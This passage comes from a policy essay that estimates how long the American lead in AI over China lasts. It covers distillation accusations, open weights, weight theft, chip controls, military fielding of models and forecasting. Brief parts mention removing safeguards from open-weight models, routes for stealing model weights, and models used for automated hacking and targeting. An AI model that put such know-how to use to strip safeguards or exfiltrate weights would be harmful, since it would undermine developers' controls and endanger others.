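| Company | Alleged exchanges | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion |
| Alibaba, June accusation | 29 million | 290 billion |
| Alibaba, September accusation | 151 million | 1.5 trillion |

The two Alibaba figures may overlap. By comparison, DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens of examples to pass on R1's abilities to smaller models. The alleged total for DeepSeek is below that, and the others are far above it. But some of the exchanges may have had a purpose other than training. Anthropic also alleges that some companies secretly passed their customers' requests to Claude, which would produce a lot of traffic even if nobody trained on the answers.

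American agencies support the accusations. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency named six companies in September and accused them of extracting billions of tokens since 2024. On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's committee on China published a joint report after a seven-month investigation. They found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and that American companies are helping to supply the training data. Part of the report is secret, and it is not fully independent of the earlier accusations because the committees relied partly on the agencies' advisory, classified briefings and the American developers.

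The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered Anthropic's February accusations when TechInformed reported them. China's Commerce Ministry said in September that the American claims had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). AsiaOne reports that in July talks with US officials, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitment.

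On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July and Kimi K3 had launched on 15 July, implying that the gap was too short to train a model (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot built the whole model on Fable's answers. It could still have used some of those answers late in training, or answers from older Claude models, as Anthropic had alleged in February.

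The experts Shen quotes also objected that nobody owns the copyright in a model's output. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their output to train competing models, but only by contract. Fedasiuk would therefore punish companies for fraud, such as using fake accounts, but not for distillation itself. He argues that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data.

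### How much can distillation explain?

Estimates of how much distillation has helped China catch up in AI differ widely, and most come from people with a stake in the answer. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason China has narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In July 2026, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the American lead at six to nine months and thought it could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation (Seth 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

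Epoch AI's evidence suggests that this is possible. It weakly concludes that distillation lets a company reach similar ability with several times less compute. To convert that into time, suppose that the effective compute behind the best models grows *g*-fold a year. A method that saves a factor of *k* then saves

12 × ln *k* / ln *g* months

In 2024 researchers estimated that the compute used in leading training runs was growing about fourfold a year and that better algorithms were tripling what each unit of compute could achieve each year. Together these made *g*, the yearly growth in effective compute, about 12. At that rate, a threefold saving in compute equals about five months of progress, and a fivefold saving equals about eight. Chhabra's figures imply that distillation saves the equivalent of six to nine months.

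However, the same formula can explain the lag without distillation. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. That gap alone would put the Chinese developer six months behind, which is close to the actual lag. If the compute gap between individual companies is closer to tenfold, as it is for some, the expected lag is eleven months, and distillation could explain why the actual lag is shorter. Nobody outside the companies has good enough data to choose between these explanations.

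Distillation also has limits. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, one with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) scored 73 per cent on the mathematics contest, close to R1's 80, but one with 1.5 billion scored 29. Distilled models may also do worse on unfamiliar work than on well-known tests. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center, compares them to pupils taught to pass exams. A company that wants a good reasoning model still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

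Distillation probably accounts for some months of Chinese progress, but not for most of the Chinese models' ability. It cannot put a follower ahead, and it depends on the leader selling access to its best models. Chhabra said in July that Anthropic was closing millions of accounts a week, yet in November Moonshot released a model only 64 days behind by one measure. That is some evidence against the strongest claims about distillation, although Moonshot could have collected the data earlier.

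### Open release

Publishing weights spreads a model faster than any other legal method, because the recipient needs no training run. Meta released its LLaMA model to researchers in February 2023. By June 2024, Chinese researchers, some at the army's Academy of Military Science, had described a military intelligence tool they had built on it. Meta's rules forbade military use, but Meta had no way to enforce them once the weights were on someone else's computers.

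Chinese open-weight models have since spread AI capabilities from China to US companies. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a November investigation looked at Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the Cursor coding tool, which used such models for customer help, programming and taking inventory. The House Homeland Security Committee says anyone can remove the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model with a few thousand dollars of compute.

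A developer can stop releasing weights at any time, which is the main way to slow this route, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Alibaba already keeps its best models closed, and according to the House report, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

### Theft and leaks

Meta's LLaMA shows that a restricted release can give little protection. Starting on 24 February 2023, Meta gave the weights only to approved researchers. Within about a week somebody had posted them on an online forum, and by 10 March a programmer was running the smallest version of the model on a laptop.

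Closed models have better protection, but perhaps not enough to stop a determined state. RAND's 2024 study listed 38 ways to attack a model's weights, from bribing staff to exploiting zero-days, and described five levels of security. The highest should withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. RAND thought no company could yet reach that level, and that getting there would take years and government help. Two years later, Parrack judges that the leading companies are still not on track, and calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China could take most of it overnight.

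Because weight files are large, developers can slow their theft by limiting how fast data leaves the servers. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes. A thief could copy that over a 100-megabit-per-second connection in less than two days. If the developer let only one megabit per second leave the servers that hold the weights, copying them would take about six months, by which time a better model would probably exist. Anthropic introduced such limits in 2025. They don't stop an employee with physical access to the servers from copying the weights to a portable drive.

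A thief with the weights file can run the model, remove its safeguards and distil it using its full output probabilities. A state could easily run one copy, since seven of Nvidia's GB300-generation chips, with 288 gigabytes of memory each, could hold the two-terabyte model. Running millions of copies for an army or a research programme takes far more chips, and a country with a ninth of the leader's chips can run only about a ninth as many copies.

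A thief who steals a model's weights still has to develop the next model. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast when both sides have equally good models. Suppose the victim has that advantage and one theft closes the gap completely. The victim would match the thief's next year of progress in 12/1.9, or 6.3, months, so after a year it would again be nearly six months ahead. A single theft gives the thief perhaps a year of near-equality, which could still be decisive in a crisis. Repeated thefts would prevent the lead from recovering.

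Thieves can also take designs and methods. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres while setting up a business in China. Documents like these could shorten a rival's design work, but the rival would still need a factory able to make the chips.

### Counting chips

To compare two countries' compute, analysts usually count chips of each type and convert them to a common unit, often the Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022:

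*C* = Σ *nᵢ* × *fᵢ*

Here *nᵢ* is the number of chips of type *i* and *fᵢ* is the speed of each relative to an H100. Companies' sales figures give fairly good numbers for American chips. For China, analysts have to add up legal imports, Chinese-made chips, smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad, and estimates of the last two are largely guesswork.

Parrack's ratio of nine to one between American and Chinese compute also depends on whether analysts count chips by location, owner or user. The White House claims that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on GB300 chips in Thailand, according to TechNews' *Kimi K3 遭白宮官員點名，蒸餾 Fable 並違規使用 GB300 訓練* (2026). If the United States has nine units of compute and China has one at home, but Chinese companies use half a unit of the American-owned compute abroad, the ratio of usable compute falls from 9 to about 5.7 (8.5/1.5). That is close to the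 AI Futures Project's figure of five.

### Do export controls work?

The United States banned the sale of its best AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower connections between chips, which it could legally sell to China until the United States banned that too a year later. DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train the base model for R1. The United States has since loosened and tightened the rules several times, and AsiaOne reports that it announced further limits on 16 November 2026.

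Smuggling weakens export controls by an unknown amount. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The House Select Committee on China reported that DeepSeek appears to use advanced American chips, though some of its chips were legal when it bought them.

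Chinese factories cannot yet make up the shortage. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, planned to produce about 600,000 of its best AI chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Each has about four-fifths of an H100's peak speed, so the year's output would equal about 480,000 H100s. In 2025 the American company xAI announced plans for 550,000 newer Nvidia chips at a single site, equal to some 1.4 million H100s. These figures are based on plans and peak speeds rather than counts of working chips, but correcting for that would not close the gap. Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced chip-making machines, which only the Dutch company ASML produces, and they do not have enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

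DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on chips, not money. Epoch AI found that the gap in training compute had grown, though not dramatically, and doubts that the overall gap in compute has changed much, which may be why Chinese models have not fallen steadily further behind despite the export controls on chips. It expects little narrowing over the next two or three years and is unsure about the longer term. Tang Jie, a leader of Zhipu AI, has said that the gap in ability may be widening.

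Anthropic argues that distillation makes chip controls more important, because extracting abilities at scale itself requires advanced chips. The arithmetic supports only part of this, because learning from the stolen answers takes little compute. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter the model uses. A model the size of R1 uses about 37 billion parameters per token, so training it on MiniMax's supposed 130 billion tokens would take about 3 × 10²² operations, less than one per cent of R1's total. The follower needs the chips to build a model good enough to learn from the answers, and to do its own reinforcement learning afterwards.

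Like the plutonium that Soviet spies could not supply, chips have to be obtained separately from the knowledge of how to use them. But a company can rent chips over the internet, which was not possible with plutonium.

### Two effects of better algorithms

Better algorithms help followers reach abilities that leaders already have, and help leaders reach new ones. In 2023, AI policy researchers Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown called these the access effect and the performance effect. Suppose a model's ability depends on effective compute, *E* = *A* × *C*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *C* is the number of chips. Reaching a fixed level *E*\* then takes *E*\*/*A* chips.

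If algorithmic efficiency (*A*) triples every year, an ability that needs 9,000 chips today will need 3,000 next year and 1,000 the year after. A follower with 1,000 chips can then reach it in two years without buying more. Over the same period, the leader's 9,000 chips also become nine times as effective, so the leader still has nine times the follower's effective compute. Policies that try to keep a particular ability from a rival permanently will therefore fail as algorithms improve, but the leader's margin need not shrink.

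AI capabilities can quickly become available to people with less computing power. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. A dangerous ability that now needs a data centre may soon need only a good desktop computer, so chip controls can delay its spread but not prevent it.

OpenAI's reasoning models are an example of the performance effect. DeepSeek's R1 cheaply matched o1 in January 2025, but OpenAI had announced o1's more capable successor, o3, a month earlier, on 20 December 2024. OpenAI used the same kind of training for o3 with many more chips, and later disclosed that training o3 had taken about ten times as much compute as o1.

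Some inventions, including the transformer, save more compute the larger the training run, so the company with the most chips gains the most from them even if everyone reads the same paper. Leading companies can also run more copies of their best models as researchers. Epoch AI thinks this has given them a noticeable but not decisive gain so far, and that within a few years it could widen their lead in ability even if the ratio of their chips to their competitors' stays the same.

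## Does a lead in AI models become a military lead?

A lead of a few months in AI models becomes a military lead only if the leader's armed forces put new models to use about as quickly as the follower's do. Armed forces often need years to go from having a new weapons technology to having forces that can use it. The Pentagon has taken only months to field chatbots, but the American lead over China in AI models is also only a few months. Cyber operations may be an exception, because hackers can use a new model almost as soon as they have it.

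### Horowitz on money and reorganisation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz set out his adoption-capacity theory, which holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money and reorganisation it requires. Aircraft carriers require a lot of both, so few navies have mastered them. Nuclear weapons are expensive, but a state can own them without reorganising its army. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing, yet some long-established armed groups never adopted it because it did not fit the way they fought.

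A military that invents a technology can lose the benefit to others if using it well requires reorganising. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was so committed to battleships that it mainly wanted aircraft to spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and used the carrier as a mobile airfield.

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, applied the theory to AI. He compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine because it can improve many kinds of equipment and is not itself a weapon. He expected AI to spread quickly if armed forces could adapt commercial versions, since companies everywhere have a reason to copy it and software usually spreads faster than hardware. Being first would then bring only a brief advantage, and rivals with systems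 of similar quality might compete on quantity instead.

He expected the technology to spread much more slowly if its most important uses had no civilian equivalent, such as software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed, or if only the richest countries could afford the computing power. In either case, the leading military powers would gain more from being first and lose more if they failed to adapt.

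Military AI in 2026 has features of both cases. The models are commercial products, and rivals have open-weight models that are a few months behind. The software that connects a model to satellites, drones and command posts is military, and rivals cannot download it. Horowitz was writing about narrow AI (systems built for one task), so applying his argument to today's general models goes beyond what he claimed. He did think it unlikely that any country would get far enough ahead in general AI to secure its position before others caught up.

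### Ding on spreading a technology

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a related argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He contends that a general-purpose technology most benefits the country that spreads it through the most industries, even if another country invented it or dominates the newest industry. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools across more of its industry and became the leading economy. In the 1980s, Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many observers expected it to overtake the United States, but the United States pulled ahead by using computers more widely. Ding attributes much of this success to a large supply of ordinary, well-trained engineers.

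If Ding is right, a lead of a few months in inventing AI matters very little. Electric motors supplied about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took about twenty more years to pass half, so a six-month head start in motor design would have made little difference. Under Horowitz's theory, a short lead could matter more, provided the leader's forces can use the new ability during those months.

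Ding's cases concern decades of economic growth, so they are a poor guide to a six-week war. AI can also spread faster than electricity did, because people can use it through computers they already own. But a long contest would depend on how widely each country uses AI, and the benchmark scores behind most estimates of the American lead do not measure that.

### A six-month lead that disappears

Suppose that a leader has a new model today and a follower will match it in six months. The leader's armed forces need nine months to field a model and the follower's need two. The follower's forces will have the ability in month eight and the leader's in month nine. If *L* is the lag between the models, and *F*ₗ and *F*ᶠ are the fielding times of the leader and the follower, the leader's advantage in the field lasts

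*L* + *F*ᶠ − *F*ₗ

months, which here is 6 + 2 − 9 = −1. With the same six-month lag, other fielding times give very different results:

| Leader's fielding time (months) | Follower's fielding time (months) | Leader's advantage in the field (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | −1 |
| 9 | 9 | 6 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 7 |

If both countries keep improving at a steady pace, the same thing happens with every model. The leader's soldiers use models its companies had nine months ago, while the follower's soldiers use the equivalent of models the leader's companies had eight months ago, even though the leader's companies stay six months ahead.

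If the leader cut its fielding time from nine months to one, it would gain eight months, which is more than most estimates of the whole American lead. It could not repeat this gain, because only one month of fielding time would be left to cut.

### The Pentagon's 30-day target

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has ordered its AI office to make it possible to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the order in a memo dated 9 January (Department of War, 2026). He also created a board that meets monthly and can waive internal rules, and gave seven new projects six months to show something to users. He judged moving too slowly to be a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend.

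New suppliers have taken far longer than 30 days to arrive. GenAI.mil, a website meant to give more than three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials then expected other models to follow soon. The plan to add ChatGPT became public on 9 February. In June, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) gave a new date of early July, but the model arrived on 31 August, 203 days after the plan became public. Months of security testing came first, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026), and the approval covers only unclassified work.

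This shows that approval can take as long as the whole lag between American and Chinese models. It is not a clean test of the 30-day target, because updating a model from an existing supplier should be quicker than approving a new one.

Staff may also get less from a model than civilians do. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official estimated that 20 minutes' work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. The official could not build AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, or connect GenAI.mil to an inbox. This is one person's estimate, and access may vary, since instructors were teaching Pacific Fleet sailors to build agents in July. But if the twelvefold difference is roughly right, it matters more to that official than a model six months newer.

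User counts are weak evidence of whether a lead in AI models becomes a military lead. In July, Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported a user count that is more than half of the intended staff. Two weeks earlier, Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, had put adoption below 50 per cent. The two counts may define a user differently, and someone who logged in once to try the chatbot is not using it to plan operations.

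Replacing a model in a system that soldiers already use seems faster. Early in 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, whose contract terms barred mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It ordered its staff to stop using the company's models. In May eight other companies agreed to put their AI on classified networks, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026). But Obis (2026), in *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, found that military users were slow to give up Anthropic's tools, which many in government thought better than the alternatives.

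By 10 September, about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved, according to the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, who had a stake in presenting the change as a success. He said the Maven targeting system had switched "months ago"; if so, the swap there took well under six months. He also said relying on one model had been a mistake, because the leading company can change from month to month.

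### Maven

The best-known military use of these models grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video automatically. Horowitz thought Maven was easy to adopt because it threatened nobody's status and didn't change how the services fight. He contrasted it with the X-47B, an experimental drone that could land itself on an aircraft carrier. The Navy chose not to develop the X-47B into a stealthy armed aircraft and instead bought a refuelling drone to support its piloted fighters.

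Maven has since become the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines data from many sources and helps staff choose targets. The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). US Central Command used Claude through Maven in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign against Iran, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). Claude reportedly helped with targeting for strikes on more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours (Remler, 2026, *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security). Fudan University, citing the trade publication Breaking Defense, gives the AI chief's total for the campaign as 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

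These figures do not show how much the model itself contributed. The United States also had aircraft, missiles and satellites, and it had spent nine years developing Maven. The Pentagon replaced Claude within months and kept using Maven, which suggests that much of the advantage lies in Maven and the forces it serves. A rival with an equally good model would still have to build a similar system and forces.

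### The Chinese military's use of AI models

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes little about how it uses AI, so most of the evidence comes from contracts, patents and displays. Remler cites Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which analysed PLA purchasing records and found growing use of Chinese models, particularly those of DeepSeek and Alibaba, with some units starting to apply them to intelligence work. Seventy per cent of the organisations that won AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024 were outside the traditional arms industry and did not report state ownership. Beihang University, which works closely with the PLA, has filed patents that use DeepSeek to help drone swarms deal with small, slow, low-flying aircraft.

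Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen PLA tenders that year had mentioned DeepSeek. It also reported that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a vehicle with DeepSeek on board in February, weeks after the release of DeepSeek-R1. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. A trade-show vehicle and a university's own claim are weak evidence that soldiers are using these systems.

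There is less evidence of military use for Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. Remler notes that the company earns much of its revenue from state-owned enterprises and that the US Commerce Department added it to a trade blacklist in January 2025. The House Homeland Security Committee's joint report has an annex on Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force, the branch responsible for hacking.

Two cases give a rough idea of how quickly the Chinese military fields new models. The South China Morning Post reported in March 2025 that a PLA hospital was using DeepSeek-R1 to suggest treatments, about two months after the model's release. About sixteen months after Meta released LLaMA, Chinese military researchers described an intelligence tool they had built on it. The two months in the worked example are therefore plausible for office work and medicine, but there is no good public evidence that the PLA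 can field a model for combat that fast.

China's political system could shorten the process. Remler argues that Chinese companies have no legal basis or political freedom to refuse the party, so a dispute like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic is unlikely there. Horowitz suggested that autocracies might like AI because it lets them rely less on people they do not trust. But Remler expects the PLA to have trouble fitting models into old software and existing command structures, as the US military has. He thinks Chinese models are good enough for some intelligence and planning work but not yet for wider use.

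### What else the advantage rests on

A model can speed up a campaign only if it speeds up the slowest step. If a force can find *a* targets a day, prepare *b* for attack and strike *c*, it can attack at most

min(*a*, *b*, *c*)

Suppose that sensors find 300 targets a day, staff can prepare strikes on 200, and the force has enough aircraft and missiles to hit 250. A model that lets staff prepare 1,000 strikes raises the number hit from 200 to 250, because weapons become the limit. A better model would not raise that number until the force had more weapons. Finding targets may also be harder than hitting them, as with guided bombs.

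A model also needs data that its owner can access. Hegseth ordered the services to hand over catalogues of their data within 30 days, although a May 2021 memo had already told them to create and maintain such catalogues. Staffing is another limit. Horowitz expected that armed forces would need new specialists who understand both operations and algorithms, and would have to change who gets promoted. The Pentagon's office for the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

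The largest models are too slow and use too much power for most weapons. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres a second covers 750 metres in the three seconds a distant server takes to respond, and jamming may cut the connection. Carrying the computer on board is also difficult, because one Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, while a small camera drone can hover on about 100.

Engineers can shrink a model by distilling it or by storing each weight with fewer bits. A model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 16 gigabytes at 4 bits. Remler thinks distilled Chinese models could plausibly run on military computers comparable to American ones. For such computers, as for the small modules that guide drones in Ukraine, the lead that matters is in small models that run on cheap chips. A lead in the largest models matters only as far as it helps developers make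 better small ones.

Horowitz expected a finished algorithm to need far less computing power to run than to train, but that holds only for a single copy. An army that wants thousands of agents reading intercepts around the clock would still benefit from the American advantage in compute.

### Where a lead counts at once

Remler expects AI to affect US security soonest through the PLA's cyber campaigns. Hackers need a model, a computer and a connection to the target, but they do not have to retrain an army, and they usually lose little if an attempt fails. If both sides' fielding times are close to zero, the advantage in the field is *L*, the full lag between the models.

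The gains from such an advantage can also last after it ends. An intruder who gets into a network during a five-month lead may stay there for years, and the victim cannot take back files already copied. A few months' lead could therefore be worth more in espionage than in any other military work.

In June, Remler predicted that Chinese models might be good enough in 2026 to speed up cyber operations substantially, and GLM-5.3 had probably reached that level by August. The House committees concluded from GLM-5.3's skill at building exploits that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cyber. The committees are right that a lag of about five months offers little safety, but Chinese models are still behind.

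A country's lead in models does not keep its rivals from using those models. Anthropic found that a group it believed to be Chinese had used its model Claude to run an almost fully automated hacking campaign. Weaker models can also be enough against poorly defended targets. According to the House committees, an attacker in the autumn of 2026 used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions within days.

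Intelligence analysis needs almost as little fielding as cyber operations. Analysts already work at computers, and a model that summarises reports does not have to withstand jamming or react in a fraction of a second. But the most valuable reports are secret, so the model has to run on classified networks. In May, months after the Pentagon had turned against Anthropic, there was still no date for the replacement models to reach those networks. An agency that waits that long for approval can use up most of a six-month lead before its analysts can use the model.

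## How can a forecaster estimate how long a lead will last?

A forecaster can estimate how long an advantage will last by adding the yearly risks of copying, countermeasures and leaks, converting the total into an expected lifetime, and subtracting the time its owner needs to field it. How long a lead lasts also depends on how often the leader produces something new. Good inputs are hard to find. After 1945, for example, most informed Americans expected the Soviet Union to take years longer to build a bomb than it did. AI leads are even harder to forecast because AI now does some of the research that improves AI.

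### Adding the risks

Copying here means that a rival matches the ability through its own work, and a leak is any theft or disclosure that gives the ability away. Suppose that each risk is the same every year and that none affects the others. If a risk acting alone would end the advantage after a median of *m* years, its yearly rate is

*h* = ln 2/*m*, or about 0.693/*m*

The rates add, so the average life of the advantage is

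1/(*h*₁ + *h*₂ + *h*₃)

The median life is 0.693 times the average because a few long-lived advantages pull the average up. Both cases in this table are invented. The first resembles an ability that depends on an AI model, and the second resembles a weapon that is hard to build.

| | AI ability | Hard-to-build weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to copy | 6 months | 15 years |
| Median time to counter | 3 years | 10 years |
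| Median time to leak | 2 years | 20 years |
| Sum of yearly rates | 1.386 + 0.231 + 0.347 = 1.964 | 0.046 + 0.069 + 0.035 = 0.150 |
| Average life | 6.1 months | 6.7 years |
| Median life | 4.2 months | 4.6 years |

The risk with the shortest median time has the most effect on how long a lead lasts. For the AI ability, copying ends the lead about 71 per cent of the time. Doubling the time to copy raises the lead's median life from 4.2 months to 6.5, while perfect secrecy would add less than a month. For the weapon, countermeasures matter most. Doubling the time to counter adds 1.4 years, compared with 0.8 for doubling the time to copy and 0.6 for doubling the time to leak.

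If the owner of the AI ability needs three months to field it, the median time left to use the advantage is 1.2 months. If fielding takes nine months, the median is zero, but there is still a 23 per cent chance that the advantage lasts long enough to be useful. A rival also has to field the ability after copying it, so the forecaster should include that time in the time to copy.

### Where the assumptions fail

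The risk of being copied is rarely the same every month, because copying takes a certain amount of work. If copying the AI ability took exactly six months, three out of four such advantages would last the full six months, and the median life would be six months, compared with 4.2 months under a constant risk. If copying the weapon took exactly fifteen years, its median life would be 6.7 years instead of 4.6. Secret hacking tools fail most often when they are new, so the longer one has survived, the longer a forecaster should expect it to keep working.

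The risks also affect one another. A partial leak speeds up copying, and a war makes a rival work harder on everything. If the three endings tend to come early together or late together, the advantage lasts longer than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, its median life is the shortest of the three medians, which is six months for the AI ability and ten years for the weapon. If a rival has to choose between copying and countering, the advantage ends sooner than the formula predicts, because slow progress on one tends to go with fast progress on the other.

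A constant risk also implies that the age of an advantage doesn't affect how much longer it will last. If nobody has copied the weapon after four years, the formula still gives a median of 4.6 more years. That may be right for accidental leaks, but a rival's project gets closer to completion every year.

### How often the leader must renew

A leader with several advantages can lose one and still be ahead. Suppose that new advantages appear at random times, *a* of them a year on average, and last *T* years on average. The leader then has *aT* advantages on average, and has none for a fraction e^(−*aT*) of the time.

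A leader that produces one new advantage per average advantage lifetime has no advantage 37 per cent of the time. To cut that to 5 per cent, it needs to produce three per lifetime, or one every two months for advantages like the AI ability and one every 2.2 years for advantages like the weapon. The formula assumes that advantages end independently, but a follower that releases a strong open-weight model may end a group of them on the same day.

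AI does not progress at a steady rate. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that Claude Mythos Preview scored about eight points higher on Epoch AI's capabilities index than Claude Opus 4.6 had two months earlier, a gain that used to take about six months. Anthropic estimates that progress became 1.9 times faster if the speed-up began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times faster if it began with Claude Opus 4.6, though the higher figure depends almost entirely on one model.

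### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

Forecasters after 1945 had an easier task than AI forecasters because they were watching one country, the Soviet Union, develop one weapon they already understood. The Soviets tested their first atomic bomb in August 1949.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected date of the bomb | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 | 2 years too late |
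| General Leslie Groves, head of the American bomb project | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 | 11 to 16 years too late |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | 1947 | 2 years too early |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 | 2 years too late |
| Irving Langmuir, chemist | About 1946 | 1949 | About right |
| The CIA's predecessor | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 | 1 to 4 years too late |
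| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1953 | 4 years too late |

Most of these estimates come from Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, and the last two come from Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005). Langmuir's comes from Time's *World War III Preview*, which also reports that Groves told the Senate 20 to 60 years, longer than in the testimony Gordin quotes. Houghton's *Industrial Hubris* (2014) reports that President Truman thought the Soviets would never build an atomic bomb.

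The CIA's estimates of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb got worse as the agency did more work on them. Its predecessor had given a range of 1950 to 1953. By July 1948 the CIA called mid-1953 the most probable date, and it repeated this on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test.

Part of the CIA's error came from a wrong starting date. In June 1947 its analysts believed that the Soviets had at most a small experimental reactor. They assumed that, at worst, the Soviets would then move as fast as the Americans had, and called January 1950 the absolute lower limit for a Soviet bomb. But the first Soviet reactor had started in December 1946. The Americans had needed 31 months to get from their first reactor to their first test, and adding that to the Soviet start date gives July 1949, a month before the Soviet test. These dates suggest, contrary to Steury's view,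 that American experience was quite a good guide to the Soviet timetable and that the analysts applied it to the wrong date.

The analysts moved their most probable date to 1953 because they thought the Soviets were short of uranium, despite evidence to the contrary. A source at a chemical plant in eastern Germany reported that the plant was making 30 tons of very pure calcium a month for the Soviets, when the whole United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure was used to extract uranium metal, and this was enough to produce up to 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts instead trusted prewar geological surveys and concluded that the Soviets could not have the ore. Anyone who forecasts a long American lead in AI because China is short of chips is making a similar argument, and should take evidence of smuggled or rented chips seriously.

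Gordin points out that people with the most access to secrets tended to make the worst forecasts of when the Soviet Union would get the bomb. Groves was one of the few who knew that the United States and its allies controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. He was right that uranium and industry would be the main obstacles, but he didn't foresee how far Stalin would sacrifice the civilian economy to overcome them. Institutional interests also affected the forecasts. The Air Force, which would deliver American bombs, expected a Soviet bomb soon, while the Navy expected it later.

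Many forecasters said the Soviet Union was "five years" from the atomic bomb without saying whether they meant a reactor, a test or a usable stockpile, and they gave the same answer in 1945, 1947 and 1949. A formula that assumes constant risks can lead to this mistake, because its estimate of the time remaining never gets shorter. A forecaster can avoid it by giving a calendar date for a specific event.

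### Estimates of China's position in AI

Since 2023 prominent estimates have also overstated the American lead in AI. DW says China went from being up to five years behind to just a few months. In CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, Schmidt, a former head of Google, says he had been convinced that China was two to two and a half years behind, and had been wrong. Epoch AI has found no gap longer than 14 months since 2023, so his figure was about twice the widest gap. Schmidt was estimating the gap at the time, which should be easier than forecasting how long it will last.

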